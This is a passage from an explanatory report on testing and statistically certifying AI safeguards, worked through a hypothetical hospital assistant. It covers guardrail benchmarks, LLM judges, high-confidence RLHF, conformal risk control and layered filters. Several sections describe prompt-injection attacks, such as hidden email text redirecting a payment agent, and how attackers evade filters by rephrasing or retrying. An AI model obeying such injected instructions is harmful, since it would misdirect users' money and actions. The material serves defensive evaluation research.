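| F1 score reported on its own test set | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| F1 score on "headline risk" in the finance data | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Unsafe messages caught, original instructions | 22% | 17% | 10% |
| Unsafe messages caught, finance categories added | 23% | 22% | 35% |
| Ordinary questions blocked, original instructions | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary questions blocked, finance categories added | 5.2% | 0.8% | 32.8% |

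An F1 score is high only if a guardrail catches most violations and most of what it flags is a violation. These guardrails were built to detect the topics that "headline risk" covers, such as violence, weapons and self-harm, but they scored much worse on it in the finance data than on their own tests. Part of the drop may come from the measure, because F1 depends on how common violations are in a test set, and a guardrail got credit in the finance score only if it named the right category. The share of unsafe messages caught isn't affected by either factor, and it was also low.

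Describing the new categories to the guardrails didn't solve this. ShieldGemma caught more violations but then blocked a third of ordinary questions. Almost all the other guardrails missed "Should I buy SPY today?", a request for advice about an investment fund.

The experiment tested filters rather than whole applications, and these guardrails are now old. But *Poly-Guard* (2025), a larger set of guardrail tests based on written policies, also has uneven results for finance. On one policy document, three versions of Llama Guard had average F1 scores between 0.29 and 0.66, and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety scored zero.

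### Building tests from real cases

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, show how to build a medical test set from real use. They started with 4,356 written questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. Three doctors picked 149 of these cases and altered details such as exact ages so that nobody could recognise the patients. Specialists then reviewed the cases, and the final test set included ten from each of ten specialties. For each case, the researchers collected actions a doctor might plausibly take, 4,249 in all. Three doctors rated whether each action's benefit outweighed its harm and how severe the harm could be.

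Because the ratings cover actions a doctor should take as well as actions to avoid, the test can detect omissions. The researchers tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The hospital assistant's reply about the sore calf was this kind of error.

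Leading models had already reached the top of the scale on traditional tests of medical knowledge, but Wu and colleagues don't compare each model's exam score with its harm rate, so the contrast between scores and harm is less direct than in the finance study. The harm rates also aren't forecasts of injuries, because the cases were difficult enough for a doctor to consult a specialist, and the automated grader often counted an action as omitted when the answer only implied it. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, which is a reason to include an assistant's refusals in its test results.

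The researchers also wrote ten variants of each case, changing details that shouldn't affect the advice, and every model did worse on them. To see how memorisation would affect scores, they gave two models the published 30% of the cases with the answers. Both models' scores became almost perfect on those cases but not on the unpublished ones. The hospital should therefore keep its final test questions away from anyone who is adjusting the assistant.

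A second experiment tested human interaction with AI by having 101 doctors each write plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. The doctors did better when they could use AI, but they still scored lower than many AI systems alone. Like the members of the public in Bean and colleagues' study, they often left out appropriate recommendations that the model had made.

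NOHARM's users are doctors, so the hospital can use its method but needs its own cases. Most of the test's design follows from the specification. The dose limit covers patients' questions about medicines with an approved leaflet, so the hospital could collect such questions from its telephone line, with the patients' permission, without clarifying vague wording or filling in missing details. It should test the whole application on them, including the filters, because the limit applies to the answers that patients receive.

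Testing also needs a second set of questions, from people who are trying to make the assistant fail. These questions are good for finding faults, but they can't show whether the assistant keeps to its risk budget. In the Bloomberg exercises, 57% of messages were unsafe because the testers wanted them to be, and real customers would behave very differently.

### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose the hospital's pharmacists check the answers to *n* independent test questions and find no wrong doses. If the true error rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

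(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3. After 300 clean tests, the hospital can claim only that the error rate is below 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000, the hospital needs about 3,000 clean tests. To allow for one error, it needs about 4,700 tests, and for two errors, about 6,300. The hospital must choose one of these plans in advance. If it added tests whenever the result was disappointing, an application that breaks the limit would have more than a 5% chance of passing.

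An application that only just meets the limit will usually fail such a test. An assistant with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, would answer 3,000 questions without an error only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would do so 74% of the time. The hospital therefore needs either an assistant with an error rate far below the limit or a larger test.

The formula also requires independent tests. NOHARM has 1,100 tasks, but they are 11 versions each of 100 cases, and results on versions of the same case are strongly correlated (between 0.5 and 0.85). By the usual formula for clustered samples, the tasks are worth

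1,100 / (1 + 10 × 0.5) ≈ 183 independent tests

at the lower correlation and about 116 at the higher one. Wu and colleagues allow for this when they calculate their margins of error. If the hospital reworded 300 questions in ten ways each, it would have 3,000 tests but much less evidence than 3,000 different questions provide.

The language limit, a gap of at most 2 percentage points in false-block rates, still lacks a confidence level. If the hospital chooses 95% and the filter blocks 5% of harmless test messages in both languages, about 640 messages per language are enough to show that the gap is within the limit. If the filter blocks 4.5% in one language and 5.5% in the other, the hospital needs about 2,600 per language. (These rates are illustrative.)

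### When a model marks the answers

Reading 3,000 answers takes pharmacists a long time, so the hospital might ask a second language model to judge them. The judge will make errors of its own. Its *sensitivity* is the share of wrong answers that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of right answers that it passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives an equivalent formula for failure rates:

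true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, and flags 3% of 10,000 answers. The estimated true rate of wrong answers is 0.01/0.88, or about 1.1%. That is 114 wrong answers, of which the judge flags 102. It also flags 198 of the 9,886 right answers, so about two thirds of the 300 flags are false. Without the correction, the hospital would estimate an error rate almost three times the corrected one.

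These values are realistic for a good judge. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from scientific reviewers were similar, with a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable with a weak judge, because the denominator is small. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the denominator would be 0.2, and any error in the observed rate would grow fivefold.

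What a judge is asked to do probably matters a great deal. Wu and colleagues had their automated grader match each answer to a list of specific actions. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with doctors was 0.80, about the same as doctors' agreement with one another (0.78). *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which uses several models to judge medical answers, cites an earlier study in which models that gave each answer an absolute score had an agreement of only about 0.04. It is therefore safer to ask a judge a specific question, such as whether the dose in an answer appears in the leaflet, than to ask how safe the answer is.

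The hospital can measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity only on a sample that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. If it had measured the 0.98 in the example on 200 right answers and the 0.90 on 100 wrong ones, Lee and colleagues' method would give a 95% interval for the true error rate of zero to about 3%. Judging more answers by machine would hardly narrow this interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labelled right answers.

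This is a serious problem for rare failures. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the correction into a pass-or-fail test by converting the limit on true failures into a limit on flagged answers:

flag limit = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × failure limit

They then lower this limit to allow for uncertainty about the judge. For the dose limit, the formula gives 0.02 + 0.88 × 0.001, or 2.088%, before that reduction. The judge would flag 2% of a perfect assistant's answers, so the hospital would have to know the judge's specificity extremely well to tell the two rates apart. By Feng and colleagues' formula, people would have to label about 68,000 correct answers, which is much more work than reading 3,000 answers, and a perfect assistant would still pass only half the time.

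The hospital can still save most of that work by having pharmacists check every answer the judge flags. This removes false flags, so only the judge's misses affect the estimate. If the judge screens *n* answers and the pharmacists confirm no errors among those it flags, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/(*n* × sensitivity). With a sensitivity of 0.90, the hospital needs about 3,300 answers, but the pharmacists have to read only the 70 or so that the judge flags. They also have to label enough wrong answers to establish the sensitivity. If the errors in those answers are cruder than the assistant's real ones, the hospital will overestimate how many the judge catches.

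All these methods assume that the judge is equally accurate on the labelled sample and on the test. Lee and colleagues show that wrong answers need not be equally common in both, so the hospital can add extra wrong answers to the labelled sample. But if the judge misses more errors in Spanish than in English, the hospital needs a separate labelled sample for each language.

### Building the test into training

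The hospital has so far tested an application that somebody else has finished. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, propose learning algorithms that include a test of their own results. They call these algorithms *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user of such an algorithm supplies a measure of unwanted behaviour, *g*, and a tolerated probability of error, *δ*. The algorithm must then satisfy

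Pr(*g*(*θ*) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − *δ*

where *θ* is the model that the algorithm returns. A user can set several constraints, each with its own *δ*. For the dose limit, *g*(*θ*) would be the rate of wrong doses minus 0.001, so that it is zero or less when the model meets the limit. Setting *δ* to 0.05 corresponds to the dose limit's 95% confidence. It does not mean that 5% of answers may be wrong.

In the usual design, the algorithm splits its data into two parts. It trains a candidate model on the first part, then uses the second part to calculate an upper bound on *g* that holds with probability 1 − *δ*. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the user can keep the old model or collect more data. The algorithm must not use the second part in training, because when it compares many versions of a model, some will look safe on the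 training data by luck.

Thomas and colleagues tried this on the records of 43,303 university students, predicting their grades from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with a probability of about 95%.

They also simulated choosing insulin doses for a person with diabetes. A standard algorithm often proposed treatments that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never proposed such a treatment in 200 trials, and it found improvements with three to six months of data. When there was too little data, it left the treatment unchanged.

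### High-confidence training of language models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answers that people prefer. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, made a Seldonian version. They used people's comparisons of pairs of answers to train two scoring models, one for helpfulness and one for harm. The algorithm looks for a candidate with the highest average helpfulness whose average harm score, plus a margin for uncertainty, stays below a limit. It then calculates an upper bound on average harm from held-out prompts:

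upper bound = mean + *t* × *s*/√*m*

Here *m* is the number of held-out scores, *s* is their standard deviation, and *t* is a factor from Student's t-distribution that grows as *δ* gets smaller.

The researchers used three small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. In 30 trials with the smallest one and *δ* = 0.1, the algorithm never returned a model that broke the limit. They ran it once on another model at each of five increasingly strict limits, and it met all five. Safe RLHF, an earlier method without the held-out test, failed the two strictest. GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts. It rated the new method's answers more helpful in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%. It rated them less harmful in 46% and more harmful in 29%.

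These results are consistent with the guarantee but test it only weakly. If the 30 trials had been independent, seeing no failures would put the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at 9.5%, barely under the 10% that *δ* allows. But the trials used resampled versions of the same data, so they weren't fully independent. Every candidate also passed its safety test, so the trials don't show how reliably the test would stop an unsafe one.

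### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds only if the prompts in real use resemble those in the held-out test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection. At the hospital, a new medicine or a flu outbreak could change patients' questions within days, which is one reason to repeat the tests after release. Conformal methods, which use labelled examples to set a filter's threshold, depend on a similar assumption.

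The upper bound also assumes that the average score follows a normal distribution. This is reasonable for thousands of varied harm scores but not for rare errors that either happen or don't. If the hospital scored each right dose 0 and each wrong one 1, ten right answers would have an average and a standard deviation of zero. The upper bound on the error rate would then also be zero, and the assistant would pass the test for the dose limit after ten questions. Chittepu and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't assume a normal distribution, but the hospital would then need about 1.5 million tests without an error. The exact calculation behind the 3/*n* rule needs neither a normal distribution nor that many tests.

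Even a valid bound applies only to the chosen measure of harm. In the language-model experiment, that measure is a learned score, and the same scoring model supplied the training signal, the safety test and the final check. If the model underrates some kind of harm, the error affects all three. The bound also limits only the average harm, so many harmless answers can offset a few terrible ones.

The zero point of the score is arbitrary too. The scoring model was trained only to judge which of two answers is more harmful, so adding the same number to all its scores would fit the comparisons equally well. Safe RLHF has extra training terms that raise the scores of harmful answers and lower those of harmless ones, but Chittepu and colleagues left them out. An average score below zero therefore doesn't by itself mean that the answers are safe. The hospital's count of doses absent from the leaflet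 is a much narrower measure, but pharmacists can check what it means.

Thomas and colleagues state that their framework doesn't prevent harms the user never considered. A constraint on wrong doses would not have helped the patient with the sore calf, because the assistant's reply to her didn't mention a dose.

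## How are filters set so that several limits hold at once?

Before the hospital's assistant sends an answer about medication, a second model could compare it with the approved leaflet and score it from 0 to 1, where a higher score means the dose is more likely to be wrong. The hospital then chooses a *threshold*, and a filter blocks every answer that scores above it. The patient gets a link to the leaflet instead.

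To choose the threshold well, the hospital needs *calibration data*, which are labelled examples kept apart from training. Suppose the pharmacists label 2,999 answers and find 12 with a dose that isn't in the leaflet.

| Threshold | Wrong doses passed (of 12) | Right answers blocked (of 2,987) | (Wrong doses passed + 1) / 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 7 | 15 | 0.27% |
| 0.50 | 4 | 59 | 0.17% |
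| 0.29 | 2 | 149 | 0.10% |
| 0.04 | 0 | 1,045 | 0.03% |

Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false blocks. No threshold avoids both errors, because some right answers score higher than some wrong ones.

### Conformal risk control

The dose limit allows at most 1 wrong dose in 1,000 answers. At a threshold of 0.50, the filter passed 4 in 2,999, which is too many. At 0.29 it passed 2, or 0.07%, but the hospital may have been lucky with these particular answers. *Conformal risk control*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024, adds a small margin for this. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, write it for a filter that passes every score up to *τ*:

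*τ̂* = the largest *τ* for which (misses at *τ* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

Here *n* is the number of calibration cases and *α* is the risk budget. The hospital would proceed as follows:

1. Fix the risk budget, here 0.001.
2. Label *n* cases of the kind the filter will meet in use.
3. For each threshold, count the wrong answers that the filter would pass.
4. Add one to this count and one to *n*, as if the next case were certain to be a miss.
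5. Choose the highest threshold at which the result is within the budget.

With two misses, the result is 3/3,000, which is exactly 0.001. The third-lowest score among the wrong answers is 0.30, so 0.29 is the highest threshold that works if the hospital adjusts it in steps of 0.01.

The method relies on *exchangeability*, the assumption that reordering the calibration cases and future cases wouldn't change their joint distribution. The next answer is then equally likely to be any of the 3,000. If the pharmacists had labelled all 3,000, they could choose a threshold that passes at most three wrong doses, and the chance that the next answer was one of these would be at most 3 in 3,000. Since they haven't seen the next answer, they count it as a wrong dose that passes, which can only make the threshold stricter.

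The argument also requires that a stricter threshold never increases the risk. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out that some measures of risk lack this property. For example, a hospital might limit the share of wrong doses among the answers patients see. If a looser threshold let through many more right answers and few wrong ones, this share would fall. Their version starts at the safest setting and loosens it only while every setting so far has stayed within the limit, but it needs assumptions about how smoothly the risk changes and how little the chosen setting depends on any one case. They used it to limit the share of false claims in answers to medical questions.

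### A guarantee on average, or for this filter?

Conformal risk control guarantees that the miss rate is within the limit on average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn, but the hospital draws only one. In the example, about 42% of possible calibration sets would lead to a filter with a true miss rate above 0.1%, and about 6% to one with a rate above 0.2%. The average stays within the limit because other calibration sets lead to stricter filters.

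*Learn-then-Test* (Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives a stronger guarantee. With probability at least 1 − *δ* over the calibration data, every setting it certifies meets the limit. The final test of a Seldonian algorithm offers the same kind of guarantee. For each possible setting, Learn-then-Test tests the hypothesis that the setting breaks the limit, and certifies the setting only if the calibration data would be very unlikely under that hypothesis.

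If the true rate were exactly 0.1%, two misses or fewer in 2,999 answers would occur 42% of the time, so the threshold of 0.29 fails a test at 95% confidence. The threshold of 0.04, which has no misses, just passes, but it blocks more than a third of the right answers. Labelling more answers could allow a looser threshold.

If you test many settings, a bad one may pass by luck. One remedy is to divide *δ* among the settings, so that each of 20 thresholds has to pass at 0.25% instead of 5%. Another, which doesn't require dividing *δ*, is to test the thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, and stop at the first failure. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses the second remedy.

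The hospital's specification requires 95% confidence that the dose limit holds, so the hospital needs Learn-then-Test or an equivalent method. For a less serious limit, such as how often the filter may send a patient to the leaflet unnecessarily, an average guarantee is probably enough and requires much less data.

### Several filters in a fixed order

An application usually has more than one filter, and their thresholds affect one another. Suppose the hospital's first filter alerts the nurse to possible emergencies and the second replaces doubtful doses with a link to the leaflet. If the hospital raises the first threshold, more messages reach the second filter, which then replaces doses more often than planned.

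Joshi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MultiRisk*, set such thresholds one after another. Each filter has a score, a threshold, an action and a budget. The first filter whose score exceeds its threshold determines the action, so the order of the filters expresses their priority. For filter *j*, the method requires

average of (*V*ⱼ if filters 1 to *j* − 1 pass the case and filter *j* stops it, otherwise 0) ≤ *β*ⱼ

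where *V*ⱼ is the cost of the action and *β*ⱼ is the budget. The method makes the first filter as strict as its budget allows, then does the same for the second filter with the cases that remain, and so on.

For example, the hospital might allow alerts to the nurse for at most 7% of messages and links to the leaflet for at most 3%, and count each action as a loss of 1. With 999 calibration messages, the first filter may stop 69 of them, since (69 + 1)/1,000 is 7%. The second may stop 29 of the rest. If losses vary from case to case, the method also sets the second threshold as if the first were slightly higher than it is, to allow for extra cases getting through. As in ordinary conformal risk control, the limits are guaranteed to hold on average.

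Joshi and colleagues tested the method on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset about harmful and harmless answers, using 500 questions for calibration and 500 for testing. Alpaca-7B, a small language model, answered them. Llama Guard 3 scored the answers for two groups of harms, one including violence and self-harm and the other including defamation and breaches of privacy. A third score measured Alpaca's uncertainty about its wording. All three filters replaced the answer with the same refusal, and the penalty was the refusal's unhelpfulness, as scored by a separate reward model.

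The researchers varied one budget at a time from 10% to 50% of the highest cost and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data. All three costs stayed close to their budgets. Learn-then-Test left more of the budgets unused, which Joshi and colleagues attribute to its correction for testing many combinations. Their own method did about as well without its safety margins, although this version can exceed its budgets by any amount in the worst case.

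These budgets limit how much the filters interfere, while the dose limit restricts what they let through. The experiment did not measure how many harmful answers passed. The hospital needs both kinds of limit, but sometimes no threshold can satisfy both. According to the table, the hospital would need a threshold of about 0.50 or higher to block at most 2% of right answers, but the dose limit requires 0.29 or lower, even if its guarantee only has to hold on average. The hospital would then have to find a better score or relax one of the limits.

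### A budget for each kind of field

A limit can also hold on average while the most dangerous cases break it. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that reads an email to find the amount due on an invoice. Hidden text in the email tells the agent to pay a different account. This is a *prompt injection*, an attack that places instructions in material the model reads. Of the fields in the payment request, the email may properly influence the amount but should never determine the account.

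Suppose a filter checks every field and its errors may not exceed *α* on average. If fields of kind *r* make up a share *p*ᵣ of all fields, the error rate for that kind can be as high as

*α* / *p*ᵣ

In the researchers' data, fields that determine where an action goes, such as a recipient or an account, made up about 12% of the total. A 1% limit on errors across all fields would allow errors in about 8% of these fields if every error fell there. In one test with a 10% limit, the overall error rate was 2.9%, but the filter passed every recipient or account that an attacker had changed.

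The hospital's dose limit has the same weakness. If 5% of medication answers are about blood thinners, an overall limit of 0.1% allows as many as 2% of those answers to contain a wrong dose. (The 5% is illustrative.)

Rahman and colleagues apply conformal risk control separately to each kind of field, with its own calibration cases, threshold and budget. Their score compares a field's similarity to the untrusted text with its similarity to the user's request. When a field scores too high, the software restores a trusted value if there is one, and otherwise rejects the call or asks a person.

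They tested this on recorded runs of six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from two sets of prompt-injection tests, AgentDojo and InjecAgent.

| | No defence | One threshold for all fields | A threshold for each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that changed a high-risk field | 39.7% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| Tasks completed if flagged calls are rejected | 35.1% | 27.4% | 9.9% |
| Tasks completed if flagged fields are restored | 35.1% | 35.0% | 25.2% |
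| Harmless fields changed or blocked | 0.0% | 16.4% | 30.6% |

With this protection, the agents completed far fewer tasks, and the software interfered with almost a third of harmless fields. The drop in completed tasks might be smaller in live use, because the researchers replayed recorded runs, so the agents couldn't look for another way to finish after a block.

Most of the benefit came from setting a separate threshold for each kind of field. When the researchers kept the thresholds fixed and changed the model or the type of attack, separate thresholds always stayed within a 2% limit, even without the conformal margin. The margin helped when they recalibrated on the new conditions, lowering the worst error rate from 2.9% to 0.8%.

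The budget's meaning also depends on how common attacks are. Between 85% and 94% of the fields in these tests were under attack. If attackers targeted only 1 field in 100, a filter that let every attack through would have an error rate of at most 1% and still meet a 1% budget. Rahman and colleagues therefore also describe a version that calibrates only on attacked fields and limits the share of those that get through.

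The hospital's code already takes the patient's identity from the login, so that field needs no budget. In a booking request, the clinic and the date could have strict budgets, and the free-text note to the receptionist could have a looser one.

### When the judge gives only a verdict

Moving a threshold requires a score, but many commercial language models don't provide the probabilities behind their answers. If the hospital uses such a model to judge whether a message is an attack, it may get only "block" or "allow". The hospital can still change the judge's instructions, and each new wording gives a different balance of misses and false blocks.

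*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) uses Learn-then-Test to choose among such wordings. In its first method, Certified Prompt Search (CPS), a language model writes 20 prompts from training examples. The researchers then run each prompt on held-out attacks and calculate an upper bound on its miss rate, dividing *δ* by 20. Of the prompts whose bound is within the limit, they choose the one that lets through the largest number of harmless messages. If no prompt qualifies, the method returns nothing.

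Their second method, CRISP, repeatedly rewrites prompts based on earlier results. If a prompt already meets the limit, CRISP revises it using training examples of harmless messages it wrongly blocked; otherwise, it uses training examples of attacks the prompt missed. To keep the held-out attacks a fair test, CRISP reveals only that the results on them confirm the bound from the training data or, if they don't, a rounded figure. The search stops after too many such disclosures.

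The researchers tested both methods on prompt injections, leaks of confidential instructions and disclosures of personal information, with *δ* set at 10%. With GPT-5.4 mini as the judge, CRISP had these results on BIPIA, a set of texts in which some contain hidden instructions:

| Limit on missed attacks | Attacks missed in the final test | Harmless texts passed |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original prompt) | 38% | 93% |
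| 30% | 18% | 89% |
| 20% | 14% | 85% |
| 10% | 1% | 78% |

CRISP found a certifiable prompt in all 12 combinations of two judges, two sets of prompt injections and three limits, while CPS found none in 4 of them. To check the guarantee, Jawad and colleagues repeated CRISP on 50 random splits of the BIPIA data for each of two limits. It returned a prompt in 99 of the 100 runs, and all 99 prompts met their limits in the final test.

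The hospital would want to miss far fewer attacks than limits of 10% to 30% allow. BIPIA's 903 held-out attacks would have been enough for CPS to certify a limit of about 0.6% for a prompt that missed none of them. But a stricter prompt would have blocked more harmless texts, and even at the 10% limit the judge blocked more than a fifth of them.

The guarantee covers single attempts, but an attacker can try again. Jawad and colleagues tested 30 attacks, with up to 100 variants of each. At most two of the 30 got past the prompt that CRISP had certified at 10%, compared with about 80% for a prompt from GEPA, an optimiser that has no limit on misses. This is encouraging for the certified prompt, but neither the certificate nor a test with 30 attacks guarantees the same result against other attackers.

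### When the future differs from the calibration data

Exchangeability can fail because users respond to the filter. For example, a patient who doesn't want to wait for the nurse may learn to leave out the words that trigger an alert.

Rahman and colleagues simulated a similar change in attacks by removing the attacker's exact wording from the text that their score relied on. A single threshold calibrated on the original attacks then let through 4.8% of altered recipients and accounts on average and 60% in the worst case, above the limit of 2%. Recalibrating the separate thresholds on the new attacks brought errors back below 0.1%. But the score had become almost uninformative, so the software met the limit by changing or blocking 84% of harmless fields.

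Their paper also gives a general bound. If the cases change after calibration, the average risk is at most

*α* + TV

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to any event. Suppose the hospital introduces a new medicine, and 5% of questions are soon about it while the rest stay the same. The distance is then 5%, and the bound on wrong doses rises from 0.1% to 5.1%. The assistant probably won't get every question about the new medicine wrong, but the old calibration data can't rule it out. The hospital has to label some of the new answers to find out.

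Prinster and colleagues address the shift an organisation causes when it replaces a safe model with a new one. Users' questions stay the same, at least at first, and the organisation can calculate how much more or less likely the new model is to give each of the old answers. Their method weights the calibration cases by these ratios, then limits how far the new model may depart from the old one. This requires the probabilities of whole answers under both models, which a hospital that rents its models may not be able to get.

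### When there are too few cases

Conformal risk control adds one imaginary miss to those observed, so with *n* cases the budget can't be below 1/(*n* + 1), even if the filter misses none. A budget of 1% needs at least 99 cases, and 0.1% needs at least 999. Learn-then-Test at 95% confidence needs about three times as many.

The minimum applies to each group with its own budget. Passwords and other credentials were so rare in Rahman and colleagues' data that each calibration set contained at most 22. The researchers had to combine credentials with other high-risk fields to certify a 1% limit. No credential error got through in the tests, but the certificate covers only the combined group, so the average could again hide a problem with credentials.

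To apply the dose limit to blood thinners alone, the hospital would need about 3,000 answers about them. Blood thinners account for 5% of medication questions, so the hospital would have to wait for about 60,000 medication questions or collect questions about blood thinners separately. Questions written for this purpose are quicker to collect, but they may be easier or harder than those patients ask, in which case exchangeability fails.

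### Targets that no filter can meet cheaply

Kotte asks whether a target is achievable at all. Suppose a model is wrong in a share *μ* of cases, and a filter has to keep the share of errors among released answers at or below *α*. Even if every answer it withholds is wrong, it has to withhold at least

(*μ* − *α*) / (1 − *α*)

of all answers. A model that is wrong 24% of the time can't meet a 10% target unless the filter withholds at least 15.6% of its answers. More calibration data or a better statistical method won't change this.

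Kotte tested six open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on eight datasets that involved extracting names or structured data, answering questions and taking multiple-choice exams. Using three statistical bounds, Kotte could certify filters for only 51, 72 and 80 of the 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, with targets from 5% to 20%. Filters for extracting structured data were easy to certify because the models made few errors. No combination could be certified on one set of factual questions, where the models were wrong about 80% of the time on average. None of the certified filters broke its target in the main test.

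These models are smaller or older than the best current ones, which would make fewer errors and so meet more targets. Unlike the basic version of conformal risk control, Kotte's guarantee holds with 90% confidence and covers only the answers that the filter releases.

Kotte also calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, such as from news articles to informal internet text. The filters broke a 10% target in 14 of 16 transfers. Adjusting the threshold after each answer did not help, because the models were wrong in at least 40% of cases on every new dataset. A monitor that withheld answers until it had enough evidence avoided all violations. It had to be given the correct answer even for cases it withheld, so pharmacists at the hospital would also have to check the blocked answers.

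The hospital's dose limit is feasible by this standard. Its assistant gave a wrong dose in 12 of 2,999 answers, or 0.4%, so with a perfect score the filter could meet the limit by withholding 0.3% of answers. At the threshold of 0.29, it actually withholds 5.3%. Most of the difference comes from right answers that score higher than some wrong ones, so improving the score could spare many patients a needless link to the leaflet. In Kotte's tests, the best score on seven of the eight datasets came from asking the model the same question ten times and measuring how well the answers agreed. Combining several scores ranked answers slightly better, but every combination of limits that could be certified this way could also be certified with a single score.

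## How safe is a system built from several imperfect safeguards?

So far the hospital has tested and tuned its safeguards one at a time. It may know how often the emergency filter and the dose filter each fail, and how often a booking goes wrong. It can't work out from these figures alone how often the whole assistant fails, because that also depends on whether the safeguards do different jobs or the same job, and on how often they fail in the same conversation.

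### When every safeguard has to work

Suppose the assistant handles urgent messages correctly in 99% of conversations, avoids giving an unapproved dose in 98%, and avoids changing the wrong appointment in 97%. Each requirement has its own safeguard, and a conversation goes well only if it meets all three requirements.

Out of 100 conversations, one breaks the first requirement, two break the second and three break the third. If these six failures happen in six different conversations, the other 94 go well. If they overlap as much as possible, they affect only three conversations and 97 go well. In general, for *n* safeguards with reliabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

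*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ − (*n* − 1) ≤ reliability of the system ≤ the smallest *p*ᵢ

The assistant is therefore at least 94% reliable, no matter how the failures depend on one another. If the failures were independent, the hospital could multiply the three figures and get 94.1%, barely better than the worst case. In practice, one confusing message may mislead several safeguards at once, which would push the true figure towards 97%, so assuming independence is cautious here.

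The worst case gets worse as requirements are added. If each of ten requirements is met in 99% of conversations, as few as 90% of conversations may meet all ten.

### When one safeguard is enough

Suppose the hospital adds a second dose filter, and either filter can block an answer. A wrong dose reaches a patient only if both filters miss it. Engineers call this kind of backup *defence in depth*. If each filter misses 5% of wrong doses and the misses are independent, only 0.25% get past both.

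Multiplying failure probabilities in this way quickly produces tiny numbers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which several safety techniques, if independent, would have a one in ten billion chance of all failing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* states that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", and points out that the multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently.

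If they don't, the probability that both filters miss the same case is

*m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ* √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the misses. A correlation of 0 means that the misses are unrelated. For filters with equal miss rates, a correlation of 1 means that they always miss the same cases. The table uses two safeguards that each fail 5% of the time.

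| How the failures are related | System fails, if both safeguards have to work | System fails, if one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 10% | 0% |
| They are independent | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Their correlation is 0.5 | 7.4% | 2.6% |
| They always coincide | 5% | 5% |

Correlated failures make a system more reliable than independent failures would if both safeguards have to work, but less reliable if one is enough. In the second case, a correlation of 0.5 raises the failure rate more than tenfold. The second filter still catches 95% of all wrong doses at that correlation, but less than half of those that the first filter missed.

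Two filters' misses can be correlated even if different teams build the filters with no contact, because some cases are hard for everyone. As an illustration, suppose that 10% of wrong doses are hard to recognise, perhaps because the assistant wrote "half a tablet with each meal" instead of a number. Each filter misses 41% of these and 1% of the rest, which makes 5% overall. Even if the misses are independent among the hard doses and among the rest, both filters miss 1.7% of all wrong doses, almost seven times the 0.25% expected from multiplying their overall miss rates.

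The filters may also share a source of error. Both dose filters compare the answer with the approved leaflet, so if the leaflet is wrong, both will pass the wrong dose. A third filter that uses the same leaflet would not catch the error.

A second filter also adds false blocks. If each filter blocks 2% of harmless answers, together they block between 2% and 4%, depending on how much the blocked answers overlap. The hospital could instead block an answer only when both filters flag it. False blocks would then be at most 2%, but a miss by either filter would let a wrong dose through, so the miss rate would be between 5% and 10%.

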